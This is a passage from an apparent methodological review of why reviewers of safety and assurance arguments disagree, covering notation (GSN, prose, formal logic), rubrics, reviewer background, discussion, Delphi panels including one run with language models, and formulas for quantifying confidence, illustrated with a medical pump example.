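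Sometimes the notation leaves it unclear whether an argument has a gap. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, analyses the context element in GSN, a box that links a phrase in the argument to details elsewhere. In one of his examples, the top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. The argument supports this with lower claims that the developer has adequately reduced five risks: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction. A context box links to a list of credible hazards, but the argument includes no claim that the list is complete.

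A reviewer can read this diagram in two ways:

1. The box is a definition. It tells the reader which hazards the developer means by "credible hazards". The argument is then missing a premise, because nothing in it rules out a sixth hazard.
2. The box is an implicit claim. By placing it there, the developer asserts that the list is complete and correct. The premise is then present, and the reviewer should ask what supports it.

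Authoritative sources support each reading. The 2011 version of the GSN standard says that developers should not use context for information meant to support the validity of a claim, which rules out the second reading. But a well-known proposal from the same year for structuring safety arguments treats context as something that can be true or false and needs its own supporting argument. Tim Kelly, who developed GSN, and Graydon both co-wrote the proposal.

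If two people review the insulin pump independently, the ambiguity may show up as a disagreement in which one lists a missing premise and the other does not. Graydon is more concerned about reviewers who divide up a large argument. The first takes the box as a definition and has no reason to check whether the list is complete. The second reviews a lower part of the argument, takes the box as a claim and assumes that a colleague has checked it. Neither reports a problem, so the system may go into use with a serious hazard that nobody has addressed.

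The infusion pump argument has a similar ambiguity in its context, which is adult patients on general hospital wards. A takes this as a limit on the claim, so use on a children's ward is outside the argument. B takes it as a prediction that hospitals will use the pump only for adults on general wards, and objects that nothing would stop a nurse from wheeling it elsewhere. They could argue about children's wards for a long time before discovering that they disagree about what the context statement means.

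Graydon proposes to restrict context boxes to definitions, each written as a term followed by its meaning. Reviewers would judge the argument as if the meaning had replaced the term. Anything the developer wants to assert would need its own claim, so Graydon's revised insulin-pump argument adds the claim that the hazard log contains all credible hazards. The infusion pump argument already makes a similar claim, since its first lower claim is that the developer has identified every way the pump can deliver too fast.

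He reasons from the published definitions and invented scenarios without testing any reviewers, so his analysis shows that the two readings are possible but not how often reviewers adopt different ones. He also acknowledges that the new definition will achieve nothing unless people use it.

### When should a reviewer stop looking?

A reviewer can always raise another doubt. If the developer answers the point about free flow with a valve, the reviewer can ask whether the valve might stick, then whether anyone tested it with thick liquids, and then whether the gauge used in those tests was accurate. Diemert and colleagues report that practitioners lack a rule for when to stop looking for defeaters.

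Without a stated standard, the length of a reviewer's list of defects depends partly on what the reviewer thinks the list is for. One reviewer may stop after finding the free-flow defect, believing it is enough to reject the pump argument. Another may reach the same verdict but continue, to give the developer a full list of repairs. Their lists will overlap little, even if the first reviewer would have found everything on the second's list by continuing. Reviewer A in the Greenwell study made a similar choice by ceasing to flag a repeated flaw.

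Deciding when to stop is harder for a reviewer who is inclined to accept the argument, because no single observation can justify stopping. One reviewer might stop after checking every item on the FDA's list of hazards, and another after a day without a new objection. Under the second rule, a less imaginative reviewer stops sooner.

The stopping point also affects any measure of confidence that counts defeaters, even when the argument's weaknesses stay the same. Suppose A raises ten defeaters and the developer answers all but two serious ones, for a score of 0.8. B raises the same ten and then ten more. If the extra ten are trivial and the developer answers them all, the score rises to 18/20, or 0.9. If they are difficult and the developer answers only four, it falls to 12/20, or 0.6.

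### Do written standards help?

Huang and colleagues tested whether written rules produce consistent scores. Two assessors independently scored 15 security measures in each of two open-source projects, KServe and vLLM, which developers use to run AI models. The measures included limits on how often users can send requests, an incident response plan and automatic vulnerability scans. A published rubric defined four levels for each measure, from 0 (weakest) to 3 (strongest), and a list specified which files could count as evidence. Both assessors worked from the same frozen copy of each project.

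| Measure of agreement | Result | Expected by chance (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 60.0% | 32% |
| Within one level | 96.7% | 68% |
| Kappa, unweighted | 0.41 | 0 |
| Kappa, penalty equal to the number of levels apart | 0.58 | 0 |
| Kappa, penalty equal to the square of that number | 0.73 | 0 |

Agreement was clearly better than chance, but with only 30 pairs of scores, the 95% interval for the unweighted kappa is wide, from roughly 0.18 to 0.65. The two assessors were about equally strict. Of the 12 disagreements, the first gave the higher score in five and the second in seven.

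Huang and colleagues emphasise that almost all of the disagreements were by a single level. But in half of the 18 matches, both assessors gave a 0. If each 0 counts as a finding that a measure is missing, the first assessor listed 13 missing measures and the second listed 12, with 9 in common. The overlap is 9 of the 16 measures that either assessor listed, or 56%, which is high compared with the results for assurance arguments. However, in 7 of the 12 disagreements, one assessor gave some credit for a measure and the other gave none. The rule that missing evidence scores 0 could not help with these, because the assessors disagreed about whether the evidence was missing.

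The assessors disagreed mostly where the evidence was a written description with no separate file or automated check to back it up. For example, a project's documentation may describe scanning for vulnerabilities without any sign that the software enforces it. The only two-level disagreement was on this measure, for which the first assessor gave KServe 0 and the second gave it 2.

After scoring independently, the assessors looked at the disputed evidence together and kept the lower score where the evidence was still ambiguous. This gives every project a single score for each measure, but the earlier figures are a better measure of how consistent two assessors are.

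Huang and colleagues expect the disagreements to have little effect on their method's final results, which rate how feasible various attacks are. However, the difference between a score of 0 and a score of 1 can change a rating. If one essential defence against an attack scores 0, the attack gets the highest feasibility rating regardless of the other defences. A score of 1 can lower that rating by one level.

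The study had no comparison group without a rubric, so it cannot show how much the rubric helped. The task was also much easier than reviewing an assurance argument. The assessors knew which 15 measures to look for and which files to open, and the researchers had chosen those measures because they could leave visible evidence in the files. The assessors scored each measure separately, and a formula combined the scores. They did not have to judge whether the measures together made the project secure, or notice if an important one was missing.

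A rubric for the pump argument could include questions about whether the tests covered a failed sensor, a wrongly set threshold and a broken speaker. Two reviewers would probably agree on the answers. If the rubric also included a question about whether the argument omits any premises, each reviewer would still have to find the free-flow problem alone. The experiments on intelligence reports suggest that written criteria may not solve this, since the students had such criteria and practice in applying them did not improve agreement on the logic of the argument.

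Written standards therefore seem more useful for choices that someone can settle in advance than for judgments about the substance of an argument. Such choices include what confidence means, how to treat missing evidence and how to read a context box.

### Differences in risk tolerance

A regulator who writes down a standard has to decide which differences between reviewers to remove. Some are misunderstandings, such as the two readings of the context box, which the developer can clear up by saying what the box means. Others are disagreements about facts that more evidence may settle, such as whether the laboratory's test rig is reliable.

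Reviewers can also reach different verdicts because they tolerate different amounts of risk. Suppose A and B both think there is a 90% chance that a nurse will stop the pump in time. A considers that good enough because the pump replaces an older and more dangerous one, while B thinks patients should not face a 10% chance of a late response. They understand the argument the same way, and neither has made an error that more evidence could correct. A hospital with few nurses on its night shift could reasonably demand more certainty than the manufacturer does. Such a difference is harder to defend between two reviewers who work for the same regulator, since both are supposed to apply the regulator's tolerance rather than their own.

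To tell these cases apart, someone has to ask each reviewer how likely the claim is to be true and, separately, how likely it needs to be. A single question about whether the evidence is sufficient combines these two judgments. A cautious reviewer may also understate their confidence, saying 70% when they believe 90%, to make the developer run more tests.

Huang and colleagues' method separates evidence from risk tolerance. The assessor scores the evidence, and the system's owner sets or approves a rating of how serious a successful attack would be, which reflects how much harm the owner will tolerate. If those involved disagree about the seriousness, the method records a range and uses the higher figure in official summaries. The researchers did not test this rating process. They could not know how other people would use the public projects they assessed, so they gave every attack the same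 rating.

The method's rule for ambiguous evidence makes the separation between scoring evidence and deciding how cautious to be less clear. An assessor who is torn between 1 and 2 and writes down 1 has made a decision about caution, but the record shows it as a score for the evidence. If the assessor recorded both scores, as the method does for seriousness, the owner could decide how cautious to be.

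## How do a reviewer's background and familiarity with the notation matter?

Reviewers who follow the same written standard may still notice different things. A nurse, a logician and the engineer who designed the alarm would probably raise different objections to the pump argument. Their objections could differ because of their knowledge of infusion pumps, training in logic, role in the project or experience with the notation. These attributes tend to occur together in real reviewers. The alarm's designer, for instance, knows pumps well, wants the pump approved and may have drawn the GSN diagram. If the designer and an outside reviewer disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which attribute caused it.

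Each attribute should help a reviewer find some defects and may make others harder to see.

| Attribute | Defects it should reveal | Defects it may hide |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | Evidence that does not match real use, such as response times from a pump with a louder speaker | Missing premises that an expert takes for granted |
| Training in logic | Circular reasoning, irrelevant evidence and conclusions that do not follow | False premises in an argument whose logic is sound |
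| Role in the project | Weaknesses that would cause the reviewer trouble later, such as an alarm that nurses on the reviewer's own ward could not hear | Weaknesses in the reviewer's own work, or ones the reviewer would have to pay to fix |
| Experience with the notation | Misused symbols, such as a context box that contains an unsupported claim | Faulty content in a diagram with a familiar shape |

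Knowledge of the field helps a reviewer judge the claims in an argument, but can also lead them to overlook what is missing. An engineer who has spent years on this manufacturer's pumps may know that they always have a valve against free flow, and may read the argument as if it included one. An outsider is more likely to notice that the argument contains no claim that two minutes of the fastest delivery is harmless, but cannot judge whether it is. The developer can answer the outsider's objection in a sentence if the new pump has the valve, but if it doesn't, the engineer has accepted an argument for a dangerous pump.

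Differences in background can greatly reduce the overlap between two reviewers' lists of defects without making either reviewer worse. In an invented example, an argument has ten defects, of which five take knowledge of pumps to find and five are gaps in the reasoning. An expert has an 80% chance of finding each pump defect and a 20% chance of finding each gap. An outsider's chances are the reverse.

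| Pair | Defects both find, on average | Defects at least one finds | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts or two outsiders | 3.4 | 6.6 | 52% |
| One expert and one outsider | 1.6 | 8.4 | 19% |

Every reviewer here finds five defects on average, so a study that compared only the number of defects found would show no effect of background.

### Developers, operators and users who reviewed each other

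*Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders* (Kuramitsu, 2015) reports a case study in which people with different roles reviewed each other's claims. The system was ASPEN, a website where university students write and submit programming exercises. A programmer from a software firm argued that the software was dependable. A systems engineer from another firm, with more than ten years' experience running web services, argued that the service would be dependable in operation. An instructor from another university represented the users, and Kuramitsu took part as the owner.

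No regulator oversaw the service, so Kuramitsu relied on incentives. The assurance case recorded who had written each part of it, and anyone who did not object to a claim shared responsibility if it later caused a problem.

The development review led to 10 revisions and the operation review to 2. The operator raised nine objections to the developer's claims. For example, the developer claimed that students' programs would never be lost because the system stored them in a repository, but the operator replied that there were no backups if a disk failed. The user could not suggest any weakness in the operator's argument and only asked for a help desk. Kuramitsu attributes the difference between the reviews to expertise, since the user knew little about operating servers and trusted the operator.

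That explanation is plausible, but the number of revisions is a weak measure of a review. The counts match the version numbers of the assurance case, which went from 12 to 22 during the development review and from 27 to 29 during the operation review. A version might contain one small change or several large ones. Some revisions may reflect a compromise, because the operator often asked for more evidence than the developer could provide and the owner had to mediate. Two revisions would also be a good result if the operator's argument was already sound.

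The two reviews also differed in more than the reviewers' expertise. The user and the owner took part in both, but the operator reviewed the developer's claims in the first, and the developer reviewed the operator's in the second. The developer's evidence was mostly other people's experience reports from the internet, and some claims had no evidence at all, so the operator had plenty to criticise. Operators also have to deal with badly written software every day, while developers are less affected by badly run servers. The operator's persistence may therefore owe as much to role as to expertise, and a study with one person in each role cannot separate the two.

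A later failure suggests that having a stake in the outcome is not enough. The operator had claimed that the servers could scale out, which means adding capacity as traffic grows, and nobody objected even though the operator had never tested this with real traffic. The servers then went down in the middle of a class, and the operator took three weeks to discover that traffic had risen too fast for them to keep up. The argument rested on the assumption that 100 students would submit work from home, with at most five connected at once, but about 40 students in a classroom had used the site together. Spotting the defect required combining an instructor's ability to foresee how a class would use the site with the operator's ability to foresee what that would do to the servers.

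Unfamiliar notation was probably not the main obstacle. The participants were new to assurance cases, but Kuramitsu reports that none of them had difficulty reading the diagrams after a one-hour lecture on GSN. He did not test their comprehension, though, and following a diagram is easier than judging whether the evidence in it is good enough.

### Notation and the people who write arguments

Notation can affect a review by changing what the author writes. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, describes an experiment on whether notation influences how people structure their arguments. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, cites the experiment as some evidence that GSN leads to confirmation bias, because someone who draws a GSN diagram sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. The experiment tested authors, so it does not show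 that reviewers are more likely to accept an argument written in GSN.

Hobbs also reports that his employer, BlackBerry QNX, prepared six assurance cases between 2010 and 2016 for its operating system, which is used in products where failures can be dangerous. The company wrote two versions of each case. It used GSN for the first because external auditors expected it. The second was a Bayesian network, which attaches probabilities to the claims, because that convinced the company's own safety engineers.

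For its 2018 certification, the company kept GSN but asked its engineers to record every reason to doubt that the system was safe, and then try to eliminate each doubt. They found more than 20 problems that the company had missed. In earlier years, for instance, programmers had confirmed that they published the results of an automatic check whenever they submitted new code for review. When asked whether they could think of an exception, some replied that colleagues did not always publish new results after revising the code.

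This is a company's account of its own work, with no comparison group. Some of the problems may have been new in 2018, and a second look with any method might have found others. The symbols hardly changed, so the improvement probably came from asking people to look for faults. The auditors were used to GSN, yet they had accepted all six earlier cases. Hobbs notes that an audit could have found the problems he describes, but none did.

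### Diagrams, prose and tables

According to the SCSC, the key benefit for companies that adopt GSN is that all the main stakeholders understand the safety argument better. Some practitioners agree. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues report interviews with nine people who worked on safety-critical software, two of them assessors at a US certification agency. Four of the nine said the diagrams were easy to understand. One assessor said the diagrams give an overview that a reader can easily build in their head.

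However, the group rated navigating large assurance cases, especially as diagrams, as the biggest challenge. Five people recommended adding text and tables. A safety analyst said he used GSN only in small amounts, with text around each diagram to explain it.

Companies typically write their assurance cases as free text, according to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024). Developers then don't have to learn a notation, but the argument is harder to verify, and readers struggle to find information in a large case. Large cases written in a notation draw the same complaint.

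The best format may depend on the reader. Holloway, in *Safety Case Notations*, suggests that people who prefer words to pictures may find GSN confusing, and says he certainly does. He sketches five text formats as alternatives, from ordinary prose to a layout like a school geometry proof. He also points out that the clearest safety case in the Greenwell study, which he co-authored, was in prose.

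The two reviewers found only 2 fallacies in the Swiss repository case, which was written in prose, compared with 43 in the two shorter GSN cases. Prose may have helped the Swiss authors argue clearly, or it may have made their fallacies harder to see. Their argument may also simply have been better. Each case had a different subject and different authors, so comparing the counts does not isolate the effect of notation.

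*Assurance Arguments for the Non-graphically-inclined* (Heavner and Holloway, 2017) proposes continuous prose that spells out every step for assessors who know little about the system. Assessors who know more might do better with a table, which can leave some steps for them to fill in. The proposal draws on psychological studies in which beginners learned more from fully explicit texts, while readers who already knew the subject benefited from working out what was missing.

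Those findings may not apply to review, because an expert who fills in a missing step may learn more from the document but may also supply a missing premise without noticing that it is missing. A format that helps readers learn about the pump could therefore be a poor choice for finding the free-flow defect. Heavner and Holloway introduce the formats but do not test how well assessors use them.

No published experiment appears to have given readers the same assurance argument in GSN, prose and tables and compared how well they understood it. In 2008, Holloway wrote that a good experiment on notations would be very difficult to design, which probably explained why nobody seemed to have done one. The closest evidence comes from other documents:

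- The experiments in *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* tested how well people could answer questions about security risks from a table or a diagram. Tables worked better for simple questions and, in some cases, for complex ones. One of the paper's reviewers asked whether the questions had accidentally favoured tables, which led the researchers to run a further experiment with 61 professionals.
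- In an experiment on descriptions of business processes, some participants had formal training in describing such processes and others did not. Both groups understood a process significantly better after reading a text version. Only the trained readers gained significantly from a diagram.

If the result for business processes also holds for assurance arguments, reviewers with different training would differ more in how well they understood a GSN diagram than in how well they understood prose. But these experiments measured comprehension, and a reviewer who fully understands what an argument says can still fail to notice what is missing from it.

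### Is formal notation worth its cost?

Some computer scientists want to go beyond diagrams and write at least part of the argument in symbolic logic, so that a computer can check the reasoning. This appeals for review because a proof checker gives everyone the same answer about whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Rushby has argued that this would leave scarce experts more time for the questions that need human judgment.

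In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon asks whether the benefits of formalising assurance arguments outweigh the drawbacks. He surveyed 20 papers that proposed some kind of formalisation and found none with substantial evidence of a benefit. Among the proposers, only Rushby clearly acknowledged that the benefit was a hypothesis that needed to be tested by experiment.

A computer can detect only formal fallacies, which are flaws that remain visible when meaningless symbols replace all the terms. One example is using the conclusion as a premise. Graydon illustrates what a computer cannot detect with a program that receives the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank. The program concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river, whereas a person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings.

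Graydon considers none of the seven kinds of fallacy that Greenwell's reviewers found in real safety cases to be strictly formal. A proof checker on its own might therefore have missed all 45 fallacies they found. The sample was only three safety cases, but that is more evidence than the proposals offered. A proof checker would also remove only disagreement about an argument's form, which is probably where reviewers disagree least.

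Supporters of formal notation reasonably reply that it would force authors to state premises they might otherwise leave out. The claim that the pump's alarm prevents overdose would not pass a proof checker until the author added a premise about how much harm two minutes of delivery can do. Every reviewer could then see and question that premise. But the author could instead pass the check by adding a rule that the top claim is true whenever the three lower claims are. Graydon points out that only a human reviewer can tell whether such a rule is justified. The reviewer would still need to think of free flow.

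The main drawback of formal notation is that fewer people could read the argument. Software engineers usually learn symbolic logic at university, but managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may not, and they need to understand why a system is safe before they change how it works or approve it. If formal fallacies are rare and readers make more mistakes because they cannot follow the symbols, formal notation could make systems less safe. It could also increase disagreement, since some reviewers would check the logic themselves and others would have to trust it.

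Opinions in industry are mixed. One group of researchers in Graydon's survey split each security argument into a formal part and an informal part that supported its assumptions. Some of their industrial partners saw no use for the formal part and wanted to go straight to the informal one. The safety engineers at BlackBerry QNX, however, had wanted something more mathematical than GSN, although a Bayesian network is not a logical proof.

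Graydon proposes several experiments to settle the question. In one, volunteers would read either a formal or an informal version of the same argument, and researchers would measure their speed and comprehension and record their training. In another, assessors would judge whether evidence was sufficient, with and without formal notation, and researchers would measure how much the assessors agreed with each other.

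### An experiment that would separate the attributes

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of any of the four attributes on people who review assurance arguments. Hobbs's experiment looked at notation, but its participants wrote arguments rather than reviewing them. The experiments on security risks and business processes varied the notation for readers of other kinds of document. In the ASPEN study, role and knowledge changed together, so their effects can't be separated. The evidence on training in logic comes from Greenwell's two reviewers, of whom the better-trained found a wider variety of fallacies.

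An experiment could separate the effect of notation from that of domain knowledge by giving one argument, in two notations, to two groups of reviewers. The researchers would write a longer version of the pump argument with ten planted defects, five that require knowledge of pumps to notice and five that an outsider could notice. They would produce it in GSN and in prose, and somebody else would check that both versions contained every claim, piece of evidence and planted defect. They would then recruit 32 engineers who had worked on infusion pumps and 32 with similar experience in railway safety. A random half of each group would read the GSN version and the rest would read the prose.

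To isolate the effect of knowing about pumps, all the engineers would get the same lesson in GSN, the same instruction to act as an independent assessor, and the same amount of time to work alone. A short logic test and a question about previous use of GSN would show whether the pump engineers and railway engineers also differed in logical skill or experience with the notation.

Researchers can assign reviewers a notation at random but not a career, so a difference between reviewers with different careers might have another cause. Researchers could partly overcome this by recruiting extra railway engineers and briefing half of them on how pumps fail. If the briefed engineers found more of the defects that require knowledge of pumps, that knowledge would be the likely cause. If they also missed more of the gaps in the reasoning, that would be good evidence that people who know the subject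 supply missing premises without noticing.

The sample of 64 would be large enough to detect only fairly big effects. Suppose the share of planted defects that a reviewer finds has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an invented figure. The experiment would then have about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 14 points between the two notations, or between the two groups of engineers. Heavner and Holloway suggest that the better notation depends on the reader's knowledge. The experiment would have the same chance of detecting this only if the effect of notation differed by 28 points between pump engineers and railway engineers.

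The researchers would need to compare which defects reviewers found as well as how many, because two reviewers with equally long lists may have found different defects. They would compare the overlap between two reviewers from the same group with the overlap between a pump engineer and a railway engineer who read the same version. Sixteen pump engineers who read the GSN diagram form 120 pairs with one another and 256 pairs with the 16 railway engineers who read it. If domain knowledge causes disagreement, the mixed pairs should overlap less. If they overlap about as much as the same-group pairs, most of the disagreement must have another cause, such as repeat variation.

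The same method could test training in logic by giving some reviewers a short course on fallacies. The effect of a reviewer's role is harder to test. Researchers could tell half of the reviewers to imagine working for the manufacturer and the other half to imagine working for the regulator, but an imaginary employer is a much weaker influence than a real one, so real jobs might still matter even if the instruction made no difference.

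## Do discussion and calculation bring reviewers to agree, and on the right answer?

When reviewers disagree about an argument, the usual remedy is discussion. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, report that all 19 practitioners they interviewed had used review to gain confidence in a case. One called an open discussion between several reviewers and the case's authors the best way to gain qualitative confidence, while another thought that people relied on peer review too much. Another remedy is to have each reviewer score the parts of the argument, then use a formula to calculate confidence in the top claim from those scores. Either remedy can increase agreement among reviewers without making their conclusions more accurate.

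### Agreement before and after a meeting

The interview study also shows how much discussion can raise agreement, though among the researchers themselves. Two analysts labelled each of 589 passages from the transcripts with one to three codes for the topics it raised. They worked alone, then met to discuss every passage on which they differed. The researchers calculated the overlap between the two analysts' codes for each passage, as for two lists of defects, and averaged the results.

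| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 71% | 98% |
| Detailed codes | 57% | 97% |

Picking detailed codes at random would have given about 2% agreement, so the analysts agreed substantially even before they met. At the meeting, each could keep a code that the other rejected. They could also redefine a code or add a new one, so part of the rise in agreement may have come from changing what the codes meant. That is a sensible way to develop a set of codes, because there is no correct answer. It would be more worrying if two reviewers of the pump argument redefined "adequate evidence" until both could sign the approval.

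The 57% is a better guide than the 97% to whether another pair of analysts would choose the same codes, because each analyst knew the other's choices by the time they reached 97% agreement. If the meetings made the analysts more consistent, their private codes should have matched better on later transcripts than on earlier ones, but Diemert and colleagues report only the overall averages.

### Why reviewers change their minds

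Agreement between reviewers after a discussion reveals little about their accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose two reviewers each reach the correct verdict on 80% of arguments, and their errors are independent. Before they talk, both are right on 64% of the arguments, both are wrong on 4%, and they disagree on 32%. They then discuss each disagreement until they reach a joint verdict.

- If whoever is right always persuades the other, the joint verdict is correct on 96% of the arguments.
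- If A always gives way to B, it is correct on 80%, so the discussion adds nothing to B's opinion.
- If whoever is wrong always persuades the other, it is correct on 64%.

A and B agree on every argument in all three cases.

Several things could lead A to agree with B that the pump argument fails. A may learn something relevant, if B mentions the appendix that describes the quieter speaker. A may defer to B, who is more senior, without being convinced. Or A may be anchored, which means that hearing an opinion early pulls A's own judgment towards it. If B opens the meeting by announcing 40% confidence, A may settle on 55% instead of the 80% A would otherwise have given, and may sincerely regard the 55% as an independent judgment.

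Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, expects anchoring to affect assurance decisions. He thinks it plausible that even a weakly supported opinion can become a reference point in the negotiations around a case, and that people will then revise it too slowly when new experience contradicts it. He also warns that decision makers can become more confident in an analysis than the technical experts who produced it. His position paper gives reasons to look for these effects in assurance reviews but does not measure them.

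An experimenter could separate the causes by giving the appendix to only the senior reviewer in some pairs and only the junior reviewer in others. If reviewers mainly exchange information, pairs should reject the argument no matter which reviewer has the appendix, but if they mainly defer, pairs should reject it more often when the senior reviewer has it. Varying who states their confidence first would show the effect of anchoring.

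Nobody seems to have tested whether discussion brings reviewers of an assurance argument to agree on the right answer, and the nearest evidence is mixed. The students who practised rating intelligence reports in groups moved closer to the experts' ratings as well as to each other's, which suggests that they had learned something useful. But when an outside team reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case, several significant doubts in its members' private notes did not carry over into their joint work.

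### The Delphi procedure

The Delphi method tries to keep the exchange of information while reducing deference and anchoring. A coordinator manages the exchange, and the reviewers do not meet. For the pump argument, it could work as follows:

1. The coordinator gives every reviewer the same argument and the same question, such as how likely it is that a nurse will stop the pump within two minutes of the alarm.
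2. Each reviewer privately writes down a probability and the reasons for it.
3. The coordinator circulates the answers and reasons without names.
4. Each reviewer privately revises their answer, or keeps it.
5. The coordinator repeats the feedback and revision until the answers are close enough or the panel reaches a limit on the number of rounds, then combines the final answers.

Anonymity makes it hard to defer to the most senior reviewer, and the private first round prevents anyone from anchoring on whoever speaks first, but the group's average can also become an anchor. Suppose five reviewers begin with 95, 90, 90, 85 and 50%, an average of 82%, and only the last has read about the quieter speaker. If the coordinator circulates the numbers without the reasons, that reviewer may assume the others know better and move to 75%. The answers are then closer together and the average has risen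 to 87%, because the only reviewer with the relevant fact has given way. If the coordinator also circulates the reasons, the other four might instead drop to around 55%, which would also produce a consensus, but at a much lower figure.

Barrett and colleagues propose a version of this procedure for AI safety cases, with language models as the panelists. Some claims in such cases require a forecast, for example that a developer would take a dangerous system offline within a day. The panel is 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each copy plays a role such as economist or policy analyst and receives a summary of the previous round. The panel stops after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers falls below 10 percentage points. The invented panel above would meet that condition after its second round, with or without the reasons.

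The final figure is a weighted average that gives more weight to experts whose answers varied less between rounds, whom Barrett and colleagues regard as more reliable. But an expert who learns something from the feedback has a good reason to change their answer, so the rule could give the most weight to whoever learned the least. In the panel of five, the reviewer who had read the appendix would count for less than the four who had not.

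The main evidence for the method comes from 100 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus whose answers became known after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated on these questions than the website's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. The humans had one advantage, because they could use months of later news. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell one question from another. If 40 of the 100 answers were yes, a forecaster who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated.

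Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel to estimate the probability that each of eight defeaters to a safety case about cyberattacks held, and ran the procedure ten times. The standard deviation between runs was only 4 to 7 percentage points for each defeater. Nobody knows the correct answers. Seven of the eight averages were also between 62% and 73%, so a panel that answered "about 68%" to almost every question would have looked just as consistent. The panel's experts were copies of one model, so they probably shared its blind spots. The tests did not include human reviewers, although the proposal suggests adding them.

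On the forecasting questions, the panel tended to be wrong more often when its members' answers were more spread out, though the evidence was borderline (p = 0.053). If the same is true of human reviewers, their disagreement is worth recording, because a coordinator who passes on only the final average leaves out a sign that the average may be wrong.

### How a formula can widen or narrow a disagreement

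To calculate confidence in an argument, each reviewer scores the evidence or the lowest claims instead of judging the whole, and a rule combines the scores step by step up to the top claim. Comparing the scores shows where two reviewers differ, but the difference between their final figures depends heavily on the rule.

Suppose a version of the pump argument has five premises, all of which must be true for the top claim to be true. To keep the example simple, assume the premises are independent and the top claim certainly follows if all five are true. The probability of the top claim is then the product of the premises' probabilities. Reviewer A gives each premise a probability of 0.95, and reviewer B gives each a probability of 0.90.

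- A's confidence in the top claim is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.77.
- B's confidence is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.59.

A 5-point gap on each premise has become an 18-point gap on the top claim. A weighted average would give A 0.95 and B 0.90 whatever the weights, so the gap would stay at 5 points.

Averaging makes the reviewers look more consistent, but it is the wrong rule for this argument. If A gave four premises 0.95 and the fifth 0.05, the equally weighted average would be 0.77, the same figure that multiplication gives when all five premises score 0.95. The product would be only 0.04, so the argument would almost certainly have failed.

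Multiplication can also hide disagreement. If A gives 0.60 to the alarm tests, B gives 0.60 to the nurse's response, and each gives 0.95 to everything else, both reach 0.49 but would ask the developer for different repairs. In very long arguments, multiplication brings reviewers' results together mainly by pushing them close to zero. With 50 premises at the original scores, A's confidence is about 8% and B's is about 0.5%, a difference of less than 8 points.

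High confidence targets require reviewers to make very fine distinctions. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in a small, seven-component fragment of a safety case required about 99.3% confidence in each component. If a reviewer gave each component 98%, multiplying those figures would give only 87% for the fragment. Few people could explain why they chose 99.3% over 98% for a claim about how a company would behave in an emergency.

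### Methods that give implausible results

Most published methods are more elaborate than multiplying or averaging. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 of them. They tried to reproduce each method's published example, then changed the example to see whether the result still made sense. They found implausible results for nine methods. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for the test.

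In one test, Graydon and Holloway consider an imaginary system with 21 hazards. When the evidence about every hazard is reasonably strong, the method gives a score of 0.801 for the claim that the developer has dealt with all of them. They then cut the score for the evidence about one hazard from 0.80 to 0.05, as if there were strong reason to think that the hazard remained. Because the other 20 hazards mask the problem, the overall score falls only to 0.765, which still counts as acceptable under the method.

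They next recorded 19 of the hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence about its behaviour stayed the same, but the overall score dropped to 0.079, which is unacceptable. Two analysts could therefore reach opposite conclusions just by describing the same dangers in more or less detail. In the pump argument, one might list a failed sensor, a wrongly set threshold and a broken speaker separately, while the other might list all three as "alarm failure".

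Another method's result barely depends on whether the developer has found all the hazards. In its example, lowering confidence that the hazard analysis is complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowers confidence that the system is safe only from 90% to 86%.

Graydon and Holloway accept that a method may be useful even if it fails in unusual cases, but point out that someone would have to show this by testing how accurately typical analysts assess typical arguments. Only two of the 12 methods came with any empirical assessment. One was Cyra and Górski's experiment with students, which used the same answers to tune the formulas and to test them. The other was a survey of 21 safety experts about Nair and colleagues' method. Thirteen agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral, but nobody had measured whether it did.

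Graydon and Holloway propose repeatability as a first test. If typical users apply a method to the same argument and get different results, the method isn't measuring confidence. Repeatability isn't enough, though, because a method that always returns medium confidence is perfectly repeatable. So they also suggest checking whether different acceptable arguments for the same system receive similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

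### Choosing a rule to fit the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, present a new method in response to such problems. They previously recommended multiplying confidences or adding doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence. They no longer recommend either rule for general use, because the resulting confidence becomes very low in large arguments and reflects little of how the argument works. The new method's rules depend on how the lower claims support the higher one. The table applies the rules to their example of three lower claims with confidence 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

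| Relationship between the lower claims | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, with unknown dependence | Subtract the sum of the doubts from 1 | 0.55 |
| All necessary and independent | Multiply the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each depends on the ones before it | Multiply, using confidence in each claim if the earlier ones are true (0.90, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equal part of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
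| Each covers a separate part, with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Weighted average | 0.87 |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest confidence | 0.90 |
| Each independently removes doubts about the same claim | Subtract the product of the doubts from 1 | 0.997 |

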